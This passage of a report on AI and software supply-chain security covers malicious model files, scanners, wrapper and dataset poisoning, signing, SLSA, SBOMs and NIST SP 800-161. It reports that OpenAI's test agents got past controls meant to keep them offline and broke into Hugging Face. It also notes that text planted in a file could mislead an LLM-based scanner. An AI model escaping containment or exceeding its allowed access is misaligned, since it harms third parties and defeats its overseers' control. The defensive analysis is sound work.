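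23 / 77,974 ≈ 0.03%

or about one file in 3,400. The true rate could be higher. The researchers set aside 10,815 files that needed extra software, skipped very large ones, and watched only the loading stage. They also did not inspect the files that their tool had passed.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced where models are used after a scanner flags them. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had listed by January 2026 and searched public GitHub code for their exact names. They also searched for models that others had made by further training the flagged ones, and for Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

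| Where the flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Starting point for further training | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A single model can spread by all four routes. One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and developers had trained 24 other models from it. At least one of the GitHub projects also publishes container images built from the code that refers to the classifier.

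These numbers measure exposure to flagged models, which is much broader than exposure to attacks. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a program may name a model without ever loading it. Hugging Face made the most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences, for automated tests. The flagged model with the most derived models is YOLO11, an object detector from Ultralytics. Qin and colleagues cite a YOLO11 file from the same repository as a harmless model that three scanners wrongly flag. Further training also doesn't usually copy malicious pickle instructions, because saving the new model writes a new file. Only 43 of the 419 new models were themselves flagged, although scanners had not checked all of them.

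Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that mention flagged models and found no recurring pattern of use that included a check of the model's hash or origin. For the most common frameworks, they found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged weakness. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off a safeguard against unsafe pickle loading. Some of the omissions may be harmless, because recent versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default.

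### Scanners that match known patterns

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and list the functions it would import. ModelScan checks them against a list of dangerous functions, Fickling uses a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both. This check is difficult because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. For example, Python's `getattr`, which looks up a part of an object by name, is useful in an attack but is also needed to load YOLO models.

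Hugging Face's scan marked 21 pickle files in the popular repositories "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

Scanners also miss attacks, for several reasons:

- A scanner and a framework may look for the pickle instructions in different places inside a file, so the framework runs instructions that the scanner never read. None of the three scanners could analyse seven test files that exploited this.
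- Pickle can refer to a function indirectly, through a table that earlier instructions in the same file can change. ModelScan read two test files of this kind and passed both.
- Attackers find routes for which nobody has written a rule. Some scanners on Hugging Face still missed the Keras attack weeks after its disclosure.

### Restricted loading

A restricted loader lets Python follow the instructions in a pickle file but refuses any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch has one list for all models. *PickleBall* (2025) derives a separate policy for each library by analysing its source code to work out which functions a benign model made with that library could need. It blocks all other functions during loading.

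*PickleBall* reports that its tool stopped every known attack in the tests and loaded most harmless models. It rejected 51 of the 252 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models. Frequent rejections are also a security problem, because a developer who needs a rejected model will be tempted to switch the protection off.

### Judging how a file uses a function

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines what a file does with each function. It uses the framework's own loading code to find the pickle instructions, which avoids the mismatch that defeats other scanners. It then simulates the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records which function each would call and with what arguments. It discards the routine steps, about 86% of the total, and passes the rest to a language model, which assesses whether they look like normal rebuilding. For the YOLO11 file, the language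 model correctly identified that `getattr` was only fetching part of the detector.

In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones. It took about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the older scanners. Its reliability depends heavily on the language model it uses. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. In about a third of the false alarms, the language model's explanation described the file as harmless, but its verdict was that the file was malicious.

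An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

### Watching the model run

Digregorio and colleagues observe what a model file does instead of inspecting its contents. Their tool, RE-MOAT, runs the model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. Models running in the same framework make very similar requests, so the researchers wrote a short list of expected actions for each framework and stage. They based the lists on 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. The tool reports any action not on the list, such as a connection to a remote server while a model loads from the local disk.

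This approach needs no advance knowledge of the attack. In one test, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including four that exploited a then-undisclosed Keras weakness. It also works on formats other than pickle and can monitor predictions as well as loading. But it must run the model, which requires an isolated machine. RE-MOAT also has no protection against malicious software that hides its harmful behavior while being monitored, though Digregorio and colleagues know of no model file that has done this.

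### Detection and false-alarm rates

Two sets of tests allow a comparison. Qin and colleagues used the 1,051 files on which they tested DITTO. Digregorio and colleagues used 80 malicious and 254 harmless files, and took the labels for nearly all of them from the *PickleBall* study. The two sets of files overlap because Qin and colleagues also included files from that study.

| Defence | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or rejected |
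|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |
| ModelScan | Digregorio and colleagues | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| Fickling | Digregorio and colleagues | 0% | 37.8% |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Digregorio and colleagues | 0% | 37.8% |
| PickleBall | Digregorio and colleagues | 0% | 20.5% |
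| RE-MOAT | Digregorio and colleagues | 26.2% | 0% |

The rates from Qin and colleagues exclude files that a scanner could not read, which makes ModelScan's results look better because it could not read about a fifth of the files. Fickling's two false-alarm rates probably differ so much because Qin and colleagues used its default list, which permits only a few basic Python functions, while Digregorio and colleagues considered a mode meant for machine learning.

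RE-MOAT's 26.2% comes from 21 files that Digregorio and colleagues think should not count as malicious. When they relabelled those files as harmless, the tool made no errors. Eighteen of the 21 only print a message or do something similar, and most of the files that DITTO missed with GPT-4.1-nano were also harmless demonstrations. Relabelling the 18 is reasonable if the aim is to detect damage to the computer. Relabelling is harder to defend for one of the other three, which prepares malicious code and returns it without running it, because a buyer would want to know about that file.

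False alarms matter more than the percentages suggest, because malicious files are so rare. If 23 of 77,974 files are malicious, a scanner with DITTO's rates would catch all 23 and also flag about

0.007 × 77,951 ≈ 546

harmless files, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. With PickleScan's rates, there would be more than 22,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Both calculations are probably too pessimistic for ordinary files, because the test set included hundreds that Hugging Face's scan had left without a result.

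The pump vendor's simplest course is to choose a number-only file when the publisher offers one. If only a pickle file exists, the vendor could try PyTorch's restricted loader first. If the loader rejects the file, the vendor could scan it and then load it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

### A harmless model with an altered wrapper

All these defences examine the model file or its effects on the computer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, left the model alone and altered the files around it. A wrapper is a script that prepares each question for the model and formats the answer. The researchers changed a wrapper and its configuration file so that the two together altered the model's answers. Before each change, the wrapper made two checks:

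- *C*₁: a hidden marker in the wrapper, combined with a secret key, matches a value in the configuration file.
- *C*₂: the wrapper's hash matches another value in the configuration file.

The wrapper altered the answer only if *C*₁ and *C*₂ were both true. Anyone who inspected only the configuration file would have seen two meaningless strings.

Arif and colleagues tried this on 15 text and image models with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. On the five models in the main tests, the change succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases. It still succeeded in 68% to 82% of cases when the researchers applied any one of four defences, such as scanning the wrapper or filtering for suspicious text.

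The drop is weak evidence that the defences work. One of the four defences was a signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or configuration file. Such a signature cannot stop a separate script from adding a banner, yet the attack's success rate on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 98% to 75% with the signature in place. Arif and colleagues say that the rates also reflect how each task formats and reads the output, which may explain much of the drop. Signing the wrapper and configuration file together with the model would block the attack if the signer is honest.

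The attack also requires the secret key to be on the computer that runs the wrapper, and someone who only uploads files to a hub has no obvious way to put it there. A cruder attack would not need a key, because a wrapper is a program and can change every answer without altering the weights, as a malicious package can.

### The hub as a shared supplier

The vendor depends on Hugging Face as well as on whoever uploaded the model, because the hub stores the file, delivers it and displays the scan results. An intruder with enough access to the hub could replace many publishers' files at their genuine addresses without stealing any of their passwords.

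In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents were its own and were taking part in an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately disabled. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. According to *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset in the hub's data-processing pipeline. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two initial routes into its systems.

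There is no sign that the agents altered any public model or dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials but "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. In a passage quoted by Alger (2026), the company says that it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages. That is a stronger assurance than finding no evidence of tampering, particularly since the disclosure came out within days of the discovery.

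The agents' apparent motive also makes tampering less likely. OpenAI describes their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test, and altering other people's models would not obviously have helped with that. A vendor that recorded a model's hash before July can check whether the file has changed by downloading it again and comparing the new hash with the recorded one.

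## Checking what was received: hashes, signatures, build records and component lists

The simplest check on a downloaded component is to compare its hash with one recorded earlier, as the vendor could do with its model after the Hugging Face break-in. Other checks use a publisher's signature, a signed record of the build, or a list of everything a product contains. These checks can establish where a component came from, who approved it and whether it has changed since, but they don't involve examining what the component does.

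### Pinned versions with hashes

A developer who pins a package asks for one exact version instead of a range. Recording the hash as well ties that version to one exact file. If *h* is the recorded hash and *H* the hash function, the rule is

install only if *H*(downloaded file) = *h*

The user's own installer compares the hashes, so the check works even if an attacker controls the publisher's account or the registry. A match proves that the file is the one whose hash the developer recorded, but the file may already have been malicious when the hash was recorded. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, suggests copying the hash from the package's PyPI page. If an attacker published the release, that page shows the hash of the attacker's file.

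If the pump vendor pinned only the eight packages its developers chose, the versions of the other 52 could still change. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found that pinning only direct dependencies was ineffective, and possibly harmful, for npm projects with many dependencies. The result may not fully apply to Python, because its standard installer, unlike npm, cannot install several versions of a package side by side. The vendor can avoid the problem by recording versions and hashes for all 60 packages in a lock file. The installer's `--require-hashes` setting then rejects any package without a recorded hash, including transitive dependencies.

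### Signatures and short-lived publishing credentials

A publisher signs a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The user needs to know whose signature to expect, but doesn't need to know the hash in advance. In practice, publishers lose keys and users struggle to find the right ones. PyPI dropped support for PGP, an older signing system, and PyPI (2024) announced a replacement called attestations, which are signed statements about a release. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that worked on the feature, lists PyPI's ability to verify attestations itself as one advantage.

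PyPI's attestations use Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids permanent keys. The publisher, which may be a release process on GitHub, first proves its identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links that identity to a new key. The publisher signs the file, discards the key, and records the signature in a public log. Users can check the signature years later, and publishers can search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.

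Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after the March attack, relies on the same kind of identity check. According to Sigstore, projects that use it with PyPI's standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default. These attestations let users verify which Trusted Publisher uploaded a release, as deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* explains. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year one person safety team* reports that more than 50,000 projects have adopted Trusted Publishing. EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026) notes that it has also spread to the main registries for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby.

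The attacker in LiteLLM's October compromise used two engineers' stolen tokens to publish while Trusted Publishing was in place. This disproves Mozilla.ai's claims that Trusted Publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that an attacker cannot publish through a compromised developer account.

Attestations also help only if somebody rejects releases that lack them. Brett Cannon (2026), a Python developer, argued that attestations and lock files would have helped against the March attack. Lock files certainly would have, but attestations would have helped only with earlier preparation, because LiteLLM did not yet use Trusted Publishing and its users had no reason to find a missing attestation suspicious.

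### Signed build records

A build record states which source code, instructions and build service produced a file. A common format is in-toto, in which a signed statement combines the file's hash with claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how hard such a record is to fake. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
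|---|---|---|
| 1 | A build record exists | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| 3 | Builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing secrets | Also resists tampering during the build |

The user has to compare the build record with what they expected. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* gives the example of an attacker who builds a package from a copy of the expected repository that contains unauthorised changes. The signature is valid and the record is accurate, so the user can reject the package only by noticing that the record names the wrong source.

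This comparison would not have helped users of TanStack, the software whose compromise led to the malicious mistralai release, in May 2026. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker proposed a code change from outside the project, and an automatic process ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges. The code planted files in a cache (a store of reusable files), and the official release process later loaded them. There, the attacker's code took the short-lived identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. Their build records were valid and correctly listed TanStack's repository and release process.

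*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) called this the first documented npm malware with valid SLSA level 3 build records. The SLSA project disputes the level, because npm's records only reach level 2 and a level 3 build service would have kept the builds' caches separate. The project is right by its own definitions, but to tell the difference, users would have had to know how well GitHub isolated its builds. Level 3 also gives no protection if the malicious code is already in the official source.

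Another warning sign was that both release runs that published the malicious packages had ended in failure. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for runs that publish packages but fail would have detected the attack within minutes. Standard tools for verifying SLSA records do not check whether the run succeeded.

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification adds records of how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). These records can show whether a project's review rules were active when someone made a change. In October, the LiteLLM attacker switched such rules off, so such a record might have exposed the change to users who asked for one.

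An independent rebuild, in which someone builds the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the published file, gives stronger evidence. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs always give the same bytes, a difference shows that something went wrong in one of the builds.

### Signed models and the copies people run

Publishers can sign a model in much the same way. In the model signing format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced in 2025, a manifest lists the hash of every file, from weights to configuration, and one signature covers the whole list. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also describes work with Google's Kaggle, another model hub.

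Checking has not kept up with signing. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), verification is still manual when an organisation deploys a downloaded model. KServe, a widely used platform for running models, usually fetches them from storage without verifying them. Kliukovkin has proposed checks for both hashes and signatures. Speed is a poor reason to skip the hash check, because computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate check afterwards.

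A signature and a pinned hash work best together. Checking the signature can expose a replacement even if the attacker controls the storage and any hashes kept there. But an old, faulty model from the same publisher would still pass a signature check, and a pinned hash would rule it out.

The signature must also cover everything that affects the output. Arif and colleagues report that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because they treat templates and configuration as files that people will edit. NVIDIA's signatures cover the configuration, but not a wrapper a customer adds later.

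Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A third party often does this and publishes the result as a GGUF file. The new file has a different hash, so the developer's signature does not cover it. The third party can sign the new file, but that signature proves only who published it, and a dishonest publisher could sign a tampered version.

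Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get the same file. They describe it as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *Q* is the quantized file and *W* the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each part, *C* is calibration data, *M* covers other contents such as the tokenizer, and *E* is the computing environment. An outsider needs all five inputs to reproduce *Q*. Among the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 contained usable files, and none of these recorded the environment. For comparison, continuous tests can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte.

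The 0-out-of-198 result measures record-keeping, and GGUF has no field for recording the environment. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, but could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. After working out two missing settings, they matched seven of the eight files they tried to reproduce on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting made the output identical across all the machines they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%, so publishers could fix much of this with little effort or loss of quality. Even a perfect match would show only that the conversion was faithful, because repeating it would also reproduce any backdoor in the original weights.

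### What a dataset record should contain

The same tools can sign datasets, and *Sentry* (2025) covers both datasets and models. For the signature to be useful, the publisher also has to record how the dataset came about. The public vibration dataset would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What the pump vendor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Source | Ask the people who made the recordings about the pumps and sensors |
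| Collection date | Check whether the data predates a known break-in or a change of ownership |
| Processing steps | Repeat the filtering and labelling, and see who could have altered the data |
| Hashes | Detect changes between one step and the next |
| Licence | Find out whether it may use the data in a commercial product |

One hash of the finished dataset is less informative than a hash at every stage. Call the raw recordings *D*₀ and the result of each processing step

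*D*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*D*ₖ₋₁)

If the publisher records every step *f*ₖ and every hash *H*(*D*ₖ), someone with the raw recordings can repeat the steps and find the first stage whose hash doesn't match. The publisher also needs to record the random seeds for steps that involve chance, such as sampling.

Like the image hashes that Carlini and colleagues recommended for web datasets, these hashes reveal only changes made after hashing, so they miss any false labels already in *D*₀. To check whether the original data were accurate, the vendor needs separate evidence about the pumps, such as repair records, or an expert to relabel a sample.

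The buyer of a model has a further question, which is whether its developer trained it on the dataset in the record. A developer can publish a commitment to the training data, made by hashing every recording and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs:

*h*(parent) = *H*(*h*(left), *h*(right))

The last hash left is the commitment. To prove later that one recording among a million was in the set, the developer needs to reveal only about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. This proves the recording was in the committed set, but the developer could have trained on something else. Proving what the model was trained on requires special hardware, or cryptographic proofs that are still too slow for large models.

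### How complete component lists are

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a component list meant to help when somebody reports a bad component. After the agent-framework attack, an organisation with accurate SBOMs could have searched them for versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 instead of inspecting every machine. But an SBOM is only a statement by whoever produced it. Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe where a model came from but offer no cryptographic proof of it.

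In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set seven minimum entries for a software component list: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other identifiers, its relationship to other components, the author of the list and the time the list was created. A 2025 draft from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed adding each component's hash and licence, the tool that made the list, and the stage at which the tool made it. Neither agency designed its minimum entries around training data, but the component-list formats CycloneDX and SPDX have separate extensions for models and datasets.

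Tools often get even the basic entries wrong. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared four of them with lists that researchers had built by hand. In Python projects, GitHub's tool found 57.3% of the real components, only 33.7% of its entries were correct, and it gave the right version for 21.6% of the components it found. At those rates, a list for the pump detector would contain

60 × 0.573 ≈ 34

of its packages, about seven of them with the right version. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) measured a much better 66.6% for versions with a GitHub tool, probably because it used other projects and scoring rules. It also found that tools generally did poorly on suppliers and licences. The supplier is one of the seven minimum entries, and *sbom-unifier* (2026) confirms that tools sometimes leave required fields blank.

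The accuracy of a component list depends partly on when the tool makes it. *sbom-unifier* reports that lists made from a project's source files are widely used in practice. The detector's source files might mention only the eight chosen packages, whose exact versions depend on what the installer picks. A list made from the lock file or the installed program would be more accurate.

Many of the studies behind the general criticism of SBOM tools are small. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) lists one that used 12 artificial Python projects and another that used four projects its researchers had written. A much larger one covered about 7,800 SBOMs but compared the tools with one another, so it could show that they disagreed but not which was right. An attacker may also be able to exploit the tools' errors. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review,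 cites research in which crafted project files could change what the tools listed.

Component lists for AI models have larger gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. This overstates how well the models are documented, because the software automatically fills in entries such as the format name and serial number, and even the least documented model scored 46.6.

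The individual entries are more informative:

| Entry | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training or related datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |

Some entries, including intended use, were missing from all 97,940 lists. At least some publishers had presumably described intended use, so the software probably failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the software's limitations may have affected the results. A dataset was named more often for models with a linked research paper (64.93%, against 35.35% for the rest). A dataset's name alone is much less informative than the record described above, because it does not tell the buyer which version the developer used.

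Many of the highest-scoring models were GGUF copies, a file type that Liu and Tsai could not verify from published records. A fairly complete component list can therefore describe a file that outsiders cannot trace back to the original weights.

### Which mechanism stops which attack

The table assumes that someone performs each check. "Partly" means that the mechanism works only under the stated condition or helps only after someone has discovered the attack.

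| Attack | Pinned hash | Publisher's signature | Short-lived publishing credentials | Signed build record | Component list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain serves new content | Yes, if the maintainer recorded a hash for each item | Partly: only if the signed list includes those hashes | No: the attacker uploads nothing to the hub | No: it covers the making of the list, not later downloads | No: it lists the dataset, not each image |
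| Poisoned dataset with a correct hash | No: the file never changed | No: the curator signed the poisoned file | No: the real curator uploaded it | Partly: it can help trace the bad source later | Partly: it can show which models used the data |
| Package uploaded with a stolen token | Partly: it protects until the user accepts the bad release | Partly: only if the thief lacks the signing key | Yes, if the project has deleted its permanent tokens | Yes, if users reject releases without a record | Partly: it helps find affected machines |
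| Release built from a lookalike source | Partly: it protects until the user accepts the bad release | No, if the official process signs it | No, if the official process uploads it | Yes, if it states the true source and users compare it | Partly: only if it gives the true source |
| Malicious model file | Partly: it catches a later swap, not a file that was always malicious | Partly: it catches a swap, not a malicious publisher | No: the publisher uses its own account | Partly: it shows the file's origin, not its behaviour | No: it lists the file without examining it |

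Whether a build record can show that a release was built from a lookalike source depends on how much the record covers. In LiteLLM's October compromise, a build record that listed only the official release repository would have looked normal, because the attacker had changed where that repository fetched the program's code. Users could have caught the change only if the record listed every source that the build process fetched and they checked them all.

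If a dataset was poisoned from the start, none of the checks in the table would reveal it before training. The vendor would have to rely on the filters and tests described earlier, despite their weaknesses.

### Waiting before an update or patching quickly

Users cannot determine from hashes and build records whether a new official release is safe. A cooldown, which is a waiting period before installing a new release, gives other people time to find problems, but it also delays security fixes. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that Dependabot (GitHub's automatic updater) and package installers including npm and uv added a cooldown setting in 2025 and 2026.

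A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *d* be the number of days a user waits, and *S*(*d*) the share of malicious releases that nobody has removed by then:

risk(*d*) = *m* × *S*(*d*) + *v* × *d*

Here *m* is the expected harm from malicious releases if the user installs everything at once, and *v* is the harm from each extra day without security fixes. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. If *S*(1) is about 0.08, the first day of waiting removes about 92% of the first term. Further days can remove only the remaining 8% or so, and each adds another *v*.

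These figures support waiting a few days rather than several weeks. They are somewhat optimistic because PyPI counts time from when somebody reports the malware, not from when the attacker uploads it, and because they leave out unreported malware. The risk per day also rises sharply when attackers begin to exploit a particular flaw.

For many projects, a cooldown would add little to the time they already take to adopt fixes. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) studied Java packages and found that, where a fix was already available, the packages that needed it took a median of 151 days to adopt it. A three-day cooldown would lengthen that by 2%. The delay would matter more for a team that normally installs fixes within hours.

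Such a team can make an exception for urgent fixes. The exception should depend on a security advisory from someone other than the publisher, because an attacker who controls a package can describe a malicious release as a security fix. The pump vendor could wait three days by default and install a fix immediately if an advisory lists one of the versions in its lock file. It would then need someone to check the advisories against an accurate list of all 60 packages.

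Cooldowns make less sense for datasets and models. Security companies scan new packages within hours of release, as the Anthropic incident showed, but poisoned recordings could sit on a hub for years without anyone noticing.

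## How NIST SP 800-161 works

Hashes, signatures and component lists help only if somebody has decided which components need them, who checks them and what happens when a check fails. SP 800-161 is mainly about those decisions. It contains a method for assigning responsibility and weighing risks, and a long catalogue of controls (safeguards such as keeping a component inventory).

### Changes since the 2015 edition

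The first edition was written for US federal agencies and covered the supply chain for information and communications technology (ICT). The 2022 revision is for organisations of any kind. Boyens and colleagues dropped the term "ICT supply chain" because a cybersecurity risk can come from any supplier. One of their examples is a retailer that suffers a data breach through its heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had access to the retailer's data-sharing portal.

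The revision also expands on the family of supply-chain controls that NIST added to its SP 800-53 catalogue in 2020. Separate appendices cover a 2018 law on federal purchasing and the 2021 presidential order.

### Three levels of responsibility

SP 800-161 divides the work among three levels of an organisation. The last column applies them to the water utility.

| Level | Who acts | What they produce | At the utility |
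|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enterprise | Chief executive and the heads of finance, technology, security and purchasing | Overall strategy, policy and outline implementation plan | Directors decide how much supplier risk to accept |
| 2. Mission or business process | Programme managers, engineering and procurement staff | Strategy, policies and implementation plan for one area of work | The head of pumping sets requirements for monitoring software |
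| 3. Operational | System owners, architects, developers and contract staff | A C-SCRM plan for each system | The engineer responsible for the detector writes its plan |

The strategy states the organisation's assumptions, priorities and limits on risk, and the policy gives named roles the authority to act on them. The system plan describes the system, how important it is, the agreements with its suppliers, the controls that apply and what to do if something fails. Each level works within the limits set by the one above and reports back to it, so a serious enough problem with the detector's vendor should eventually reach the directors.

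A large organisation may also set up a central office to assess suppliers for all its departments. Boyens and colleagues acknowledge that small and mid-sized businesses may not separate the roles so clearly. At a small utility, one engineer might write both the monitoring requirements and the detector's plan, and so end up checking their own work.

### The risk cycle

All three levels follow the same four steps, which NIST took from its general guidance on managing security risk.

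| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Laws, budget, existing policies, and assumptions about threats and weaknesses | Limits on acceptable risk, priorities and a strategy |
| Assess | Importance of the system, threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | A judgement of how large each risk is |
| Respond | The assessment and the limits from the first step | A decision, and controls adapted to the system |
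| Monitor | Changes in the system or its suppliers, and evidence of how well the controls work | Reports to the level above, and a new assessment where needed |

In the first step, the utility might decide that it can tolerate a day without the detector but not a month of missed pump failures. It would then assess how the vendor's components could cause such failures. To respond, it could accept the risk, avoid it by not buying the detector, reduce it with controls, or share or transfer it, for example through insurance. If the vendor later changed owners or switched to a different pre-trained model, monitoring should detect the change and prompt a new assessment.

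The assessment depends heavily on likelihood, which NIST SP 800-161 defines as the probability that a threat exploits a vulnerability within a given time. For accidents and natural disasters, it suggests using the historical rate. For attacks, the assessor has to judge the attacker's capability and intent, which is much harder, particularly for data poisoning, because so few attacks have been confirmed.

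### Controls built on SP 800-53

The controls come mostly from SP 800-53. NIST selected the ones that matter for supply chains, added guidance on applying them to suppliers, and assigned each to one or more of the three levels. It also wrote new controls where it found gaps. The controls are grouped into 20 families. An organisation also needs SP 800-53, because SP 800-161 often gives only the additional guidance.

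One control family, SR, is specifically about supply chains and covers plans, purchasing, supplier reviews, agreements to report problems, inspection, counterfeits and disposal. The other families deal with general security, but many also apply to supply chains. For example, SI-3 covers malicious code. Boyens and colleagues point out that outsiders write most of the code on federal systems, so malicious code often arrives through a supplier.

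NIST marks some controls as part of a baseline, which an organisation starts from and then adapts. It separately marks the controls that a direct contractor should pass on to its own subcontractors.

| Control | Purpose | In the baseline | Marked for passing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-2 | Write a C-SCRM plan for each system | Yes | No |
| SR-3(3) | Make contractors pass requirements to subcontractors | No | Yes |
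| SR-4 | Record provenance | No | No |
| SR-10 | Inspect systems and components for tampering | Yes | Yes |
| SR-13 | Keep an inventory of suppliers | No | No |
| CM-8 | Keep an inventory of components | Yes | Yes |
| SI-3 | Protect against malicious code | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7 | Check the integrity of software and information | Yes | Yes |

SI-7 most closely matches the checks in the previous section. Its guidance lists digital signatures, checksums (fingerprints similar to hashes) and running code in an isolated environment before use. SR-13, one of the new controls, requires a list of "tier one" suppliers, the products each provides and how critical they are. The utility's list would include the detector's vendor but probably not the people who recorded the public vibration dataset.

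### Requirements for suppliers' suppliers

SR-3(3) is the main way for an organisation to impose requirements on companies with which it has no contract. The organisation writes a requirement into its contract with a direct supplier, along with a duty to include the same requirement in any relevant subcontract. NIST calls this "flow down".

Boyens and colleagues warn buyers against a clause that simply demands compliance with SP 800-161. A buyer has to select the controls that suit the product and write the contract language itself, since the publication supplies none. The buyer can then check compliance through the supplier's self-assessment, its own review or an independent audit. Each added requirement can raise the price, and some suppliers may decide not to bid.

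A requirement can also get lost on the way down. If each company passes it on correctly with probability *q*, the chance that it reaches a supplier *k* contracts away is

*q*ᵏ

If the chance *q* that a requirement is passed down at each contract is 80%, a figure invented for illustration, the requirement survives three contracts about half the time. Most free software comes with no contract through which to pass requirements down. Boyens and colleagues tell organisations to cover products they obtain without a purchase too, but the organisation then has to do the work that a supplier would otherwise do.

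### SR-4 as an example of a control

SR-4, for example, leaves much to the organisation. Its guidance recommends documenting provenance for systems, their components and "associated data" throughout a system's life. The control applies at levels 2 and 3, so the head of pumping might decide which systems need provenance records, and the engineer would keep the records for the detector.

Most of the guidance concerns software bills of materials (SBOMs). Organisations "should consider" producing them for suitable classes of purchased, open-source and in-house software. SBOMs should use a recognised format, contain the US government's minimum entries and be signed with a trusted key. Boyens and colleagues sensibly warn that an SBOM doesn't replace supplier assessments or the management of known vulnerabilities, and that an organisation unable to analyse SBOMs probably won't become more secure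 by collecting them.

SR-4 is neither in the baseline nor marked for passing down, so an organisation could adopt the whole baseline and still have no provenance records. If the utility wants them from its vendor, it has to add SR-4 and put specific terms in the contract.

One of NIST's invented scenarios illustrates the control's possible value and cost. A chip company considers having a critical part made by a manufacturer in a country with a history of industrial espionage. A committee compares three responses:

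| Response | Increase in cost | Reduction in impact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tracking of parts | 20% | 10% |
| Stricter provenance records and limits on shared information | 20% | 20% |
| A different supplier | 40% | 80% |

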